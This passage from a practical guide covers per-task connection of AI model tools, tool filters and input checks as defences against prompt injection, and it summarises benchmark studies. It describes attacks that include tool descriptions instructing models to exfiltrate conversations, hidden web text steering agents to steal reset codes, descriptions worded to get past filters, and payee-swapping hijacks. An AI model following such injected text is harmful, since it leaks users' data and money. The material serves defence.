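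How much those hours matter depends on the attack. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* describes an attack in which a malicious tool description contains instructions for the model to send the whole conversation to the attacker's server once the words "thank you" appear. The trigger could also be a number formatted like a bank account number. A server like this can collect more the longer it stays connected, potentially weeks or months of conversations, so connecting it for two hours would expose far less than connecting it for a month.

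The theft of the Monzo balance took a single request, so disconnecting the malicious weather server after that request, whether a minute or a month later, would not prevent it. A short connection can also reveal old data. Two hours of access to Ruth's mailbox could expose ten years of letters, and if she enables a server like Trail of Bits' halfway through a long conversation, it can collect what she wrote earlier.

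The postmark-mcp package copied only messages sent through it, so a user's losses depended on what they sent, not on how long they left it enabled. If someone had enabled it for two hours to send twenty invoices, the developer would have received copies of all twenty.

Exposure to untrusted text also depends only loosely on how long a connector stays connected. If Ruth's assistant handles every new email as it arrives, each extra day brings more strangers' text into its context. If it reads email only when she asks, the danger depends on which messages it opens, and these can include one that arrived three weeks before she connected the inbox. Any instructions the assistant has saved to memory can also remain after she disconnects it.

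Some servers can reach a user's data without going through the agent. In Croce and South's test, the Monzo server connected to the bank with its own token. If a remote server like that became malicious, it could keep reading Ruth's account even after she switched off the connector in her assistant, until the token expired and could not be renewed or she revoked the server's access at the bank.

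## How to connect tools for one task and disconnect them afterwards

Connecting tools per task therefore takes more than one switch. Suppose Ruth wants to know how much she paid her son's nursery last year. She could go about it like this:

1. She states the task narrowly: add up all payments to the nursery between April and March.
2. She lists the data and actions it needs. The data are a year of bank transactions. There are no actions, since the assistant only has to report a total.
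3. She enables the bank connector, with read-only access if she can get it, and leaves everything else off.
4. She starts a new conversation, so that nothing the assistant read earlier is in its context.
5. She lets the assistant do the task. If it asks for another connector, she finds out why before enabling it.
6. She disconnects the bank in the application.
7. She revokes the grant at the bank, unless she expects to need it again soon.

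In Claude, step 4 comes before step 3 because the switches apply to a single conversation. The user opens the new conversation, then sets the switches before typing anything.

The task in step 1 is worded narrowly partly for security. OpenAI warns that hidden text can more easily mislead an agent with very broad instructions, such as to go through someone's email and take whatever action is needed. A narrow task also makes step 2 possible, because nobody can list the tools needed for a task as broad as "sort out my taxes".

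### Getting read-only access

A read-only scope gives the best protection because the service enforces it, but users can't always choose the scope. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, users connecting Google apps can choose which apps to connect, but must approve every permission ChatGPT requests for those apps. Anthropic says Claude may request broader scopes than a connector needs if the connector doesn't list any scopes.

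When the scope is too broad, a user may be able to block individual tools in the application. Anthropic recommends that Claude users block any tool they don't need. The owner of a company account can also block tools for everyone, for example by letting Claude search email but not send it. The token may still permit sending, so the block works only while the application enforces it. The user also has to check the settings again when the connector gains new tools.

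Approval settings give weaker protection. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists an option called "Allow read actions", which lets ChatGPT read without asking and make changes if the user approves, so it isn't read-only access. If ChatGPT followed a hidden instruction to send an email, Ruth would see a prompt, and the email would go out if she clicked "Allow".

A tool's own label is even less reliable. Servers can mark their tools as read-only, but Notion's *Security best practices for Agent connections* warns that the company hasn't verified these labels on the custom servers its customers add.

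### One trip, two conversations

The nursery task needs only one connector, but many tasks need both the open web and a private account. Suppose Ruth wants her assistant to find hotels in Lisbon and email Tom a shortlist.

If she does this in one conversation, strangers' text comes in through the web and her mailbox, the mailbox holds private data, and data can leave through web requests and email. That makes 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 routes for a leak. If she also leaves her other connectors on, there are 4 × 4 × 3 = 48. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a similar attack, in which an agent looking for a restaurant finds a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to an attacker's website.

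Ruth can split the job instead. In the first conversation, she allows web access and switches every connector off. She asks for the name, price and address of three hotels under €150 a night, in no more than 150 words of plain text. A hotel review may contain a hidden instruction, but the agent has no mailbox to search. The agent can still leak anything in the conversation or its memory, so she leaves out her passport number and turns memory off if it holds anything sensitive.

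Then she reads the summary for anything that isn't about hotels, especially sentences addressed to an assistant and email addresses she doesn't recognise. She deletes any links. She asked for a short summary because she has to read every word, and she would be much more likely to miss an instruction in a long report. She also copies the text without its formatting, so that any white-on-white text becomes visible.

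In the second conversation, Ruth switches the web off and email on, but blocks the tools that read mail because the job doesn't need them. She pastes in the summary, types Tom's address herself and asks the assistant to send the summary to him. The agent can now send data out, but it has no access to private data and sees no text that Ruth hasn't checked, so neither conversation contains a complete route. If her application doesn't let her block the reading tools, one route remains, because a stranger's email could get the agent to send out private data from her mailbox.

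Her check can catch instructions but not false information. If a web page gave the wrong price, she would pass it on to Tom unless she looked it up on the hotel's own site. Once she has checked the summary, she could paste it into an email herself, so the second conversation is more useful when the assistant has further work to do, such as adapting the message for six people.

A task can also be split when information has to go from email to the web. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* suggests tracking a package with details from a connected email account and a tracking website. Ruth could ask for the tracking number in one conversation, then paste it into another that has web access but no email. Only the number passes between them, and she can check it at a glance.

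Other tasks are hard to split. OpenAI's *Getting started with ChatGPT Work* gives the example of confirming a team dinner, where the restaurant's email is in Gmail and the headcount and dietary restrictions are in Slack. Someone who copied the details from Slack by hand would already have done most of the work.

### Four ways to disconnect

People may say they have "turned off" a connector after doing any of four things, which have different effects.

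| What the user does | What it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sets connectors to load on demand | Unused tool descriptions filling the context | The agent's ability to find, load and call the connector |
| Switches the connector off in one chat | Calls from that chat | Text already in the chat, access from other chats, the stored token |
| Disconnects it in the application | Calls from the application through that account | Chats, saved files, memories, company-run indexes and possibly the grant at the service |
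| Revokes access at the service | Further use of the grant, sometimes after a short delay | Data that the application or the connector's server already holds |

After Ruth switches off the bank connector in a chat, a year of her transactions is still in the context. If she then turns on web access in that chat, a malicious page could get the agent to send those transactions out, even with the bank connector off. She should therefore start a new chat for her next task.

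Disconnecting a tool in the application has a wider effect. Anthropic says this removes Claude's access immediately, and the company also deletes the connection's tokens from its systems. But it doesn't erase information the assistant has already retrieved. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* says that existing chats, saved files and memories remain after a user disconnects an app and have to be deleted separately. If an employer has indexed a shared source in advance, the index can stay available to other authorized employees. A deleted chat can take up to 30 days to disappear from OpenAI's systems, or longer if the company has legal or security reasons to keep it.

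Some products keep less data after a tool is disconnected. According to Mistral's *What happens to my data if I disconnect a Connector?*, the company's assistant reads Gmail and Google Calendar only at the time of a request and stores no persistent copy of their contents.

Deleting a chat or turning off memory in ChatGPT doesn't disconnect any account. Uninstalling a plugin (OpenAI's term for a package of apps and instructions) in ChatGPT can disconnect every account the user connected through it. OpenAI tells developers that uninstalling a plugin in Codex, its coding agent, removes the plugin but leaves its apps installed in ChatGPT.

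A website login can also remain active after a task ends. When Ruth signs in to her electricity supplier through ChatGPT's cloud browser, the login stays available for future tasks until it expires. To end it sooner, she has to clear that site's data in the cloud browser settings. Disconnecting her apps wouldn't sign her out, because the browser keeps its own cookies and signed-in sessions.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer office tasks, runs each session in a temporary environment and removes it afterwards. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that this isolation limits where the agent's code runs, but not what Claude can read or do through connected apps. Ending a session therefore doesn't disconnect those apps.

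For stronger protection, the user also has to revoke the assistant's access from within the connected service. Privacy International's *Claude*, a settings guide from the campaign group, recommends disconnecting unwanted services in Claude and then removing Claude in each service's own settings. One reason to do both is that the first step may not revoke access on the service's side. Funnelfeedr, a service with its own connector, warns users that removing the connector in Claude or ChatGPT revokes nothing on Funnelfeedr's side. If the user revokes the connection in Funnelfeedr, the refresh tokens stop working immediately, and an assistant mid-conversation loses access within about two minutes.

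Connectors that run on the user's computer can leave an access token there. The domain-name company OpusDNS describes a common program, mcp-remote, that links an application to a remote server and saves the token in a folder on the user's disk. If the user removes the server from the application's settings, the token stays in that folder until the user deletes it too.

Google warns that an outside app may keep the data a user shared with it before revoking its access, so the user has to ask the app's maker to delete that data. Notion's *Revoke an MCP client connection* tells administrators that a member whose tokens they revoke can connect the same application again if company policy allows it.

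### Why loading on demand is not enough

Claude's "Tool access" setting has three modes. "Always available" loads every connector at the start of a conversation. "On demand" loads none until Claude searches for one that suits the request. In "Auto", the default, Claude selects which connectors to load as the conversation develops. Anthropic recommends "On demand" for people who have many connectors or whose conversations often reach the length limit.

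None of these modes limits which accounts Claude can reach. Suppose all of Ruth's connectors are enabled in "On demand" mode, and she asks Claude to summarise a web page. No bank tool is in the context at first, but if the page contains a hidden instruction to look up her balance, Claude could search for a banking tool, load it and call it, because the model that decides whether to search has just read the attacker's text.

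Anthropic's *Scale to many tools with tool search* describes a version of this search for developers, which lets an agent find and load tools from among hundreds or thousands. The search covers all the tools a developer has registered, whichever server they come from.

Loading on demand gives some protection against poisoned descriptions. If Ruth's weather server were malicious, its description would not affect a conversation in which Claude never loaded it. But its maker could write a description that matched many searches.

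### What the companies advise

OpenAI stated the per-task rule most plainly in its guidance for ChatGPT agent: "Enable only the apps needed for the current task." It also told users to avoid sensitive logins or log out when they finished. The agent's message box had a connector menu, so users could see which connectors were enabled as they typed a request.

OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and now directs people to ChatGPT Work for longer tasks. In its introduction to Work, OpenAI tells new users to install Gmail and then Slack, but includes no step for disconnecting them. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT automatically uses installed plugins when they are relevant to a request. The guide describes several ways to bring a plugin into a conversation, but no switch for keeping an installed one out of a single chat. Someone who wants to follow the old advice in Work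 may therefore have to disconnect the account after each task and reconnect it for the next. The "Always ask" permission takes less effort and requires ChatGPT to get approval even to read from an app, but the app stays connected.

For web tasks in Work, OpenAI advises users to give clear instructions, check website addresses and stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong site. By default, the cloud browser asks before visiting a new website. OpenAI also recommends using a connected app instead of the browser when the app can do the job directly. A connector with a narrow scope may well reach less than a browser signed in to the whole account, but this advice encourages people to connect more apps and doesn't include disconnecting them.

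Claude's controls are closer to the per-task rule. In its guide, Anthropic tells users to switch on the specific services they want for a conversation and turn off connectors they aren't using. However, according to the same guide, Claude can bring a connected app into a conversation on its own when the app fits the request.

According to Anthropic's advice for Cowork, a successful prompt injection has two conditions: Claude can read content from outside the sources the user trusts, and it can take actions that could harm the user. Removing either makes an attack harder. Ruth's first trip conversation lets Claude read outside content but gives it very little to act on. Anthropic also suggests creating a separate working folder for Claude instead of giving it broad file access. It recommends switching to manual approval for sensitive accounts, unfamiliar tools and work where a mistake would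 be hard to undo.

Notion instead has the user make a new agent for a specific purpose and give it as few tools and pages as possible. A company might have one agent that reads invoices and another that schedules meetings. The user chooses the tools and pages once, when building the agent, and doesn't have to remember to switch tools on or off. These agents resemble the fixed groups in the calculation with ten connectors, so a company that gives every agent the same mailbox would lose much of the benefit.

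Carnegie Mellon University's *Use ChatGPT Edu Connectors* has the most complete checklist for ordinary users. It advises staff and students to enable a connector only when a task needs it, name the source they want in each prompt, and revoke a connector's permissions immediately after a sensitive task. It also explains how to stop ChatGPT from using Gmail, Calendar and Contacts automatically. Those instructions may be out of date, because their menu names predate the switch to plugins and OpenAI's current plugin guide doesn't mention such a setting.

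None of these guides gives figures for how much the habit reduces successful attacks, or for how many people keep it up.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting that restricts many tools at once to protect people and organisations that handle sensitive data. The setting mainly targets the last stage of a theft, when data leaves through a network request.

With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT can read only cached copies of web pages, which may be old or missing. It can't do deep research or download files for analysis, and it may not display images from the web. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode also blocks live access to outside services, and changes made through apps, when either conflicts with its protections.

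This would have hindered Ruth's hotel search, since the cached prices might be out of date. ChatGPT lets her turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, but she would need to disconnect Gmail first. Otherwise, the agent could have access to both the web and her mailbox in one conversation, which she split the trip to avoid.

OpenAI says that even in Lockdown Mode, a hidden instruction can still arrive in a cached page or an uploaded file and make ChatGPT's answer wrong. The mode doesn't change memory, so it doesn't remove instructions an attacker has already planted there. It also doesn't affect network access in Codex. OpenAI warns that data could still get out through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. Check Point found hidden channels of this kind in ChatGPT.

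In company workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every app, so administrators have to decide which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them not to enable any actions, even read actions, for apps they don't trust. Rehberger's test with a custom server showed that a search query can carry private data to whoever runs the app. OpenAI considers reading from trusted apps less risky than writing to them, but still rates it a medium risk because the app can supply the data an attacker wants to steal.

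Lockdown Mode restricts the ways data can leave, which is one part of Willison's lethal trifecta, while connecting tools per task can also remove another part, the agent's access to private data. A user who does both is better protected if either fails. Lockdown Mode takes less effort because it stays on until someone turns it off, whereas the user has to connect and disconnect tools for every task.

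### What it costs the user

If Ruth gave her assistant ten tasks a day, each with two connectors, she would flip switches up to 40 times a day. If she fully disconnected the accounts after each task, she would have to sign in 20 times a day. For the bank connection, which she uses twice a year, she would only have to sign in twice a year. The effort is therefore easiest to justify for seldom-used accounts that hold a lot of private data.

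Ruth notices when she forgets to turn a connector on, because the task fails. The training site Scripps AI Enablement lists this mistake among the common pitfalls of using Claude's connectors. If she forgets to turn one off, everything still works, and she gets no reminder until something goes wrong. Leaving every connector on would therefore prevent the only mistake she regularly notices.

Repeated sign-ins also create a risk, because someone who sees the same consent screen every day will probably stop reading it. A connector may request more access when the user reconnects than it did originally. OpenAI notes that existing Google connections stay in place when ChatGPT begins requesting new scopes, but that reconnecting may require the user to approve them. This gives the user a chance to notice that the connector has changed, but a user who approves without reading could grant it more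 access than it had before.

Connecting and disconnecting tools for each task doesn't suit scheduled tasks well, because the agent needs access when the user isn't there. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes tasks that respond to new emails, Slack messages or GitHub activity and can run up to 720 times a day. It tells users to check that the app account is still connected and authorized if one of these tasks stops working. A task pauses when it reaches an action that needs approval, so a user who wants it to finish overnight has a reason to allow more actions in advance.

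ChatGPT may also create a scheduled task that the user didn't ask for, such as a weekly summary of their finances after they connect a financial account to ChatGPT Finances. Pausing a task leaves its app connected. If Ruth pauses a task that answers new email, the task stops processing messages, but Gmail stays connected. Disconnecting Gmail also stops the mailbox monitoring.

For scheduled tasks in Cowork, Anthropic advises users to start with low-risk work such as summaries, and to avoid tasks that open sensitive files, send messages or make purchases. It also recommends reviewing the results after each run and pausing tasks they no longer use. Users who follow this advice give up some of the most useful automation, but they limit what a hidden instruction could do while nobody is watching.

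Companies can also define a job's connectors in advance. Mistral's *Bringing more control over your connectors* (2026) describes automated workflows whose definitions list the connectors they need and the accounts they should use. The software sets these up when a run starts, so nobody has to turn them on by hand. Administrators can also turn off individual tools, such as one that deletes files, without removing the connector. The job still depends on stored access that works without a person present, so someone has to remove that access when the company no longer needs the job.

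## Letting software choose the tools for each task

Mistral's workflows suit jobs that a company has defined in advance. For one-off requests like Ruth's, software can choose the tools each time. With a tool filter, a model picks the tools a task needs before the agent reads any outside text, and the agent then runs with only those tools. Ruth doesn't have to turn off the unneeded tools herself, so she can't forget one.

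### How a tool filter works

Suppose Ruth asks for a summary of this morning's emails. The filter works like this:

1. The host gives a model Ruth's request and the full list of tools, with their descriptions.
2. The model names the tools the request needs, here one for searching email and one for reading it.
3. The host discards any names that aren't on its list.
4. The host starts the agent with only the chosen tools and refuses calls to any others.

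*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) reprints a typical prompt for step 2, which tells the model to keep only the tools relevant to the user's task and output their names separated by commas.

If one of the emails tells the agent to forward Ruth's bank statements to a stranger, the theft fails even if the email fools the model, because the agent has no tool for reading or sending the statements. The filter also keeps the descriptions of unneeded tools out of the agent's context, so a poisoned description on the weather server can't change how the agent uses email.

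The filter has to choose the tools before the agent reads the emails, because the attacker's text arrives with them. A filter that ran afterward could pick a payment tool because of a request in an email. Loading tools on demand has this weakness. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) defines the filter as one that selects tools from the original request and the tool list, after which the agent can call nothing else.

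*ASPI* (2026) studies agents that ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and in those cases it applies the filter after the user answers. The answer may well change which tools the task needs. But the agent may have read outside text before asking, so the filter is safest if it is given only what the user wrote.

A filter can be more precise than Ruth's switches because it selects individual tools, so it can let the agent read email without letting it send any. But it doesn't change the permissions she has granted, and any tool can become available again on the next request.

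### The first test

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that most researchers have used to test the filter. The benchmark simulates four settings: a bank, a travel agency, a Slack workspace, and an office with email, a calendar and files. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each user task with each attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 tests.

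The attacker's text appears in content that a tool returns, such as an email or a web page. A program then inspects the simulated accounts to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

An attack that addressed both the model and the user by name succeeded in 47.7% of tests against GPT-4o without a defence. With the filter, the attack success rate was 7.5%. The filter worked well because many of the user tasks only require reading, while the attacker usually needs to send or change something.

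In 17% of the tests, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack, so even a perfect filter could not have prevented it. Li, Cao and Xiao later sorted the same 629 tests by the tool calls that the user's task and the attacker need. In 524, the attacker needs a tool that the user's task doesn't. The other 105 make up the 17%. In 85 of them, the attacker needs only the user's tools with a different input, such as another recipient for a payment. The remaining 20 involve no comparable malicious call, for example because the attacker only wants to disrupt the task.

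An attacker can reuse the task's own tools in 42 of the 144 banking tests (29%), but in only 18 of the 240 office tests (7.5%). A filter is therefore less useful when someone asks an agent to make payments than when they ask it to summarise email.

### What later tests found

The table below gives results from four papers, without and with the filter. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, rescored AgentDojo's published runs of GPT-4o on 76 tasks. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, used only the banking tasks. Li, Cao and Xiao averaged their results over six wordings of the attack. Some of these wordings were weaker than AgentDojo's own, which probably explains why their rates without the filter are lower than in the other papers.

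*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher measure, the share of attacker goals that its program reached at least once. The program kept rewriting its injections and could run the agent up to 100 times for each user task.

| Study | Model | AgentDojo tasks | Attack success | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 76 from all four settings | 45.7% → 6.5% | 67.1% → 69.7% |
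| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 31 chosen at random | 69.7% → 17.4% | 85.0% → 81.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | 16 banking tasks | 46.5% → 11.8% | 79.2% → 58.3% |
| Li, Cao and Xiao | GPT-4.1-mini | all four settings | 22.3% → 2.5% | 74.5% → 54.2% |
| Li, Cao and Xiao | Qwen3-max | all four settings | 21.2% → 1.5% | 66.3% → 48.3% |
| Li, Cao and Xiao | Llama 3.3 70B | all four settings | 15.5% → 2.1% | 59.8% → 42.3% |
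| Li, Cao and Xiao | Gemma 3 27B | all four settings | 26.4% → 3.5% | 52.3% → 36.4% |

In every row, the filter prevented about three quarters or more of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The 11.8% that remained in Yu and colleagues' test is high for an attack with fixed wording, but they tested only banking, where the attacker can most often use the task's own tools.

The result from Zhang and colleagues is the most useful for judging a determined attacker. Their attack program tracks which tools the agent calls, keeps the wordings that produce new behaviour, and presents the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task. Repeating the user's request after every tool call cut a simpler attack program's success rate from 41.2% to 17.4%, but cut theirs only from 69.7% to 65.2%. The tool filter held the simpler program to 12.8% and theirs to 17.4%. Better wording helps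 the attacker less against the filter because the agent can't call a tool it hasn't been given, even if it follows the attacker's instructions.

Attacks that unfold over many steps are harder to stop. The AgentLAB benchmark spreads an attacker's instructions across search results, emails, calendar entries and files, so that the harmful action seems to follow from the earlier ones. Li, Cao and Xiao found that, for Qwen3-max, the filter reduced the success rate of these attacks from 76.3% to 40.4%.

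Zhang and colleagues also added the filter to a real product, Google's command-line coding agent Gemini CLI. They asked the agent to fix a bug from a public collection and then run a security scan. An attacker controlled the scanning tool and had ten goals, such as stealing a secret file or planting a false instruction in the agent's memory. The attack program reached nine of these goals without the filter and five with it. With the filter on, the agent still produced a patch every time, but the researchers had told it not to test its fix, so the patches may not have fixed the bug.

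A coding agent is hard to protect by filtering its tools, because its command-line tool can read files, change settings and contact websites. Keeping that one tool leaves many attacks possible. Gemini CLI restricts many of its file tools to the project's folder, but not its command line. The numbers are also small enough that chance could affect the results. For example, the simpler attack program reached one goal with the filter on that it had missed with the filter off.

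Most of these models are old, and the filter's benefit depends on how often an unfiltered agent follows an injection. Shavit ran a small live test with GPT-5.2, using ten tasks and two attacker goals for each. The injected text reached the model in all 20 runs, but the model never followed it, so a filter had nothing to prevent. Shavit therefore interprets the drop from 45.7% to 6.5% as protection for older, more easily fooled agents. Twenty runs with one known attack can't show that GPT-5.2 is safe, and models released since then still fail some of PromptArmor's tests. But with a resistant model, the filter would provide less protection and might still reduce the number of tasks completed.

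### Why some agents lost more tasks

The effect on the share of tasks completed ranges from a small gain to a loss of about 21 percentage points. Yu and colleagues attribute their loss to the filter removing tools that the task needed. The filter selects one set of tools for the whole task, so a single omission can make the task impossible. In their test, the filter also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 64.9% to 49.7%.

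With GPT-4o, the share of tasks completed under attack rose from 51.0% to 56.1%, presumably because fewer injections diverted the agent from its task. Without an attack, the share rose from 67.1% to 69.7%, but that is only two more tasks out of 76 and could be chance. Debenedetti and colleagues found that several defences increased the number of completed tasks, perhaps by drawing the model's attention back to the user's request. This effect could hide some failures caused by missing tools.

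The choice of tasks doesn't explain the larger losses well. Yu and colleagues ran 16 banking tasks three times each and got 38 successes without the filter and 28 with it. But Li, Cao and Xiao found losses of 16 to 20 points across all four settings, not just banking.

The model probably matters more. GPT-4.1 lost 3.3 points, or about one task in 31, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini lost 20.3. A weaker model may be worse at predicting which tools it will need. That can't be the whole explanation, because the four models Li, Cao and Xiao tested differ a lot in ability, yet each lost between 27% and 30% of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Such similar losses could come from something in the setup.

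One possible explanation for the lost tasks is a change that Li, Cao and Xiao made to the filter. In AgentDojo's original version, the agent continues the conversation in which it named its tools. Their server software rejected that format, so they started a new conversation with the task and the list of permitted tools. But Yu and colleagues used the original filter and lost a similar share of tasks, so the change may not be responsible. None of the four papers compares two versions of the filter on the same model, which would help to settle the question.

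A missing tool also doesn't always make a task fail. Shavit had GPT-5.2 plan the tools for each task, and it chose about four on average from lists of 11 to 28. In about 15% of the harmless tasks, a GPT-4o agent with the full list had used a tool that the plan left out. Yet the agent completed as many tasks with only the planned tools as with the full list. Shavit suggests that an agent with fewer tools may find another way to do the job, though the two sets of tools came from different models.

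Shavit's results suggest a less disruptive compromise, which is to always allow tools that only look something up in the user's own accounts. Many of the tools missing from the plans were of this kind. Allowing them cut the share of harmless tasks with a blocked call from 16.2% to 8.8%, and attackers still completed a harmful step in 9.6% of tests, the same as before. Opening web pages had to stay restricted, because a web address can carry data out.

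These figures come from checking recorded runs against the plans, on the assumption that a blocked call ends the attack. Always allowing lookups also gives the agent all of Ruth's private data in every task, so it is a poor choice for a task that includes sending email.

### When the attacker writes what the filter reads

AgentDojo puts its attacks in tool results, and Shavit assumes that the list of tools is trustworthy, but Ruth's list may not be. The filter reads every connector maker's descriptions in step 1, so an attacker can write a malicious tool's description to get the tool selected before the agent starts.

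In *Les Dissonances*, Li and colleagues tested the filter, with AgentDojo's prompt, against their helper tools, which pose as useful companions to legitimate tools. They chose ten of the real tools that the helpers had already exploited and made five attempts on each, with the helper designed to run either before or after its target.

| What the attack achieved | Helper runs before its target | Helper runs after its target |
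|---|---|---|
| The agent called the helper | 77.8% → 67.4% | 73.3% → 56.5% |
| The helper collected data | 49.4% → 51.1% | 45.8% → 61.5% |
| The helper corrupted data | 17.7% → 12.9% | 40.7% → 43.5% |

The filter made the agent less likely to call a helper but didn't reduce data theft. Li and colleagues attribute the increases to randomness in the models' output, which is plausible with so few attempts. They still considered the filter the most effective of the four defences they tried, because it removed many of the malicious tools.

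The filter sometimes removed the legitimate tool as well. When a user asked for stock prices, it dropped both the helper and the DuckDuckGo search tool that the agent needed to answer. The model may not have classified a search engine as necessary for a question about finance.

Li and colleagues got past the filter by adding one sentence to the helpers' descriptions, claiming that the tool was helpful and "necessary" for the job. The attacks then succeeded about as often as without a filter. The filter prompts a model to pick the tools a task needs, and the added sentence states that the tool is needed. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily do better, because it has no independent evidence about what the tool does.

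The filter did better on MCPTox, a benchmark that hides instructions in the descriptions of tools from real MCP servers. Li, Cao and Xiao found that it cut the attack success rate for Qwen3-max from 38.1% to 10.1%, a smaller proportional drop than the same model's fall from 21.2% to 1.5% on AgentDojo. The filter may have done better here than on *Les Dissonances* because MCPTox uses a fixed set of poisoned descriptions that weren't written to get past a filter, whereas the helpers in *Les Dissonances* are designed to look relevant. An attacker who knows that a product uses a filter would have good reason to write descriptions that get past it.

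One defense is to choose tools using descriptions that a trusted person has reviewed. Li, Cao and Xiao have the host keep two lists. The agent gets the descriptions written by the tools' makers, while the model that decides which tools to permit gets only the user's request and a reviewed list of what each tool does. A maker who adds the word "necessary" to a description may then influence what the agent tries to do, but not what the host permits.

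Reviewing tools takes continuing work, because makers often rewrite their descriptions and someone would have to decide whether each new one reflected a real change in the tool. *Les Dissonances* also warns that a tool can pass review with a harmless description and later load a different one from its maker's server. Giving the filter a saved copy of the reviewed description would keep the later one from reaching it, but would not reveal changes to the tool's code. Reviewers could also miss a well-disguised malicious helper, as app stores miss some malicious apps.

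Another response is to have the model choose whole connectors instead of individual tools. The model would see a short list such as "email, calendar, files, bank, weather", in names that Ruth or the host had assigned, and pick the ones her request needs. A connector's maker would write none of this text, so they couldn't use it to argue for inclusion. This filter would be less precise, however. If Ruth asks for a summary of her email, it enables the whole email connector, including the tool for sending, and loses the separation between reading and writing that made the tool filter work on AgentDojo.

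The host could restore some of that separation by labelling each tool as reading or writing and enabling the writing tools only when the request calls for them. Someone other than the connector's maker would have to assign the labels. This is manageable for a small set of tools. Shavit sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools by hand into 44 that read the user's own data, 24 that write or act on the outside world, and one that opens web pages. Labelling a directory of thousands of connectors would take far more work.

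### Tools that nobody could predict

Suppose Ruth asks her agent to do whatever the nursery's latest email requires. That might mean making a payment, sending a reply or adding a date to her calendar. Nobody can tell which tools the task needs until the agent has read the email, and by then a stranger's text may be in its context. The agent can't finish the task if the filter allows only reading, but a filter that allows every tool that might be useful protects Ruth very little.

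Ruth could split this task too. The assistant first reads the email with no other tools and tells her what the nursery wants. She then writes a second request, such as "pay the nursery £240", and the filter chooses tools from her words. The second request should start a new conversation because, as Debenedetti and colleagues point out, an injection in a continuing conversation could tell the agent to wait until a later task gives it the tools the attacker needs. AgentDojo didn't test this, so its success rates don't include such attacks.

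The alternative is to let the agent ask for a missing tool partway through a task. In Li, Cao and Xiao's system, a separate model reviews any call to a tool outside the plan. It receives the user's request, the tool and where each input must come from, but not the emails or web pages the agent has read. If it approves the call, the host permits it.

Midway requests raised the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 35.8% to 44.3% in a test with Llama 3.3 70B, which combined poisoned tool results with instructions planted in the agent's memory. With no defence, the agent completed 40.1%. The attack success rate barely changed, rising from 4.8% to 5.1% with midway requests. Other checks on each call's inputs provided part of that security, so a plain filter that granted extra tools without those checks would probably be less safe.

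In another experiment, the same researchers collected 285 unauthorized calls, some from real attacks and others they created by using a permission at the wrong stage or more than once. When a grant covered a tool for any purpose, the system admitted 89% of these calls. When the grant also fixed the source of the inputs, the stage of the task and the number of uses, the system admitted only five. The percentages depend on the mix of violations the researchers chose, but the lesson is that an agent that asks midway through a task to make one payment should get permission for that payment, not for the payment tool for the rest of the task.

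Shavit tested a reviewer with similar limits on what it could read. The reviewer approved 23 of 73 harmless calls that the plan had blocked and one of 238 malicious ones, a search of the user's email. Each decision took about 3.6 seconds. The reviewer rejected most of the harmless calls partly because it had no access to tool results and so couldn't check where an address or account number came from.

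An attacker can also get in through the inputs to a call, because the agent may have copied them from a malicious email. Shavit told the reviewer to treat these inputs as untrusted but didn't test text designed to persuade the reviewer. Li, Cao and Xiao found a related weakness using the AgentLAB benchmark. Instructions spread over several records could make a harmful action look like a required step, and the reviewer then sometimes approved permissions that were too broad. Attacks on the benchmark still succeeded 20% to 38% of the time, depending on the model.

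A host could send these requests to Ruth instead. If she gave her assistant ten tasks a day and it needed an extra tool in 15% of the harmless ones, as in Shavit's plans, she would see one or two requests a day, compared with up to 40 switches by hand. She would have more reason to read a rare prompt than one that appears before every call. The agent's explanation wouldn't help her much, since it may repeat one written by an attacker. She would do better to ask whether her own request could have required the tool. A payment makes sense after "do whatever the nursery's email requires" but not after "summarise this morning's emails". Even when a payment makes sense, she should check the amount and the account.

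## What per-task connection cannot stop, and the controls that can

Suppose Ruth starts a new conversation, enables only email and the bank, and asks her assistant to pay the nursery's latest bill, which came by email. A stranger has also sent her an email with a hidden line claiming that the nursery has changed banks and giving a new account number. If the assistant accepts this, it calls the payment tool Ruth wanted it to call, with the right amount, but sends the money to the stranger.

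No choice of connectors prevents this, because the attack needs only the tools that the task needs. In 17% of the AgentDojo tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, the task's tools were also enough for the attack. Li, Cao and Xiao call an attack like the one on Ruth within-tool hijacking, because it keeps the intended tool but changes an input such as the payee. They measured such attacks separately and found that the tool filter was noticeably weaker against them than against attacks that needed an extra tool.

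The user may also see nothing wrong. In an example from *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), an agent has to send a report to a supervisor, and an injected instruction adds the attacker as a second recipient. The supervisor still receives the report as expected. In another example from the paper, the agent makes no extra tool call. It summarises a $500 invoice and, because of a hidden line, reports the total as $50.

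### Checking the inputs to each call

A tool filter decides whether the agent may use the payment tool. An input check also decides whom the agent may pay with it, how much and how often. Li, Cao and Xiao's system, ToolFence, does this in four steps:

1. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. Each one covers a tool and a number of uses.
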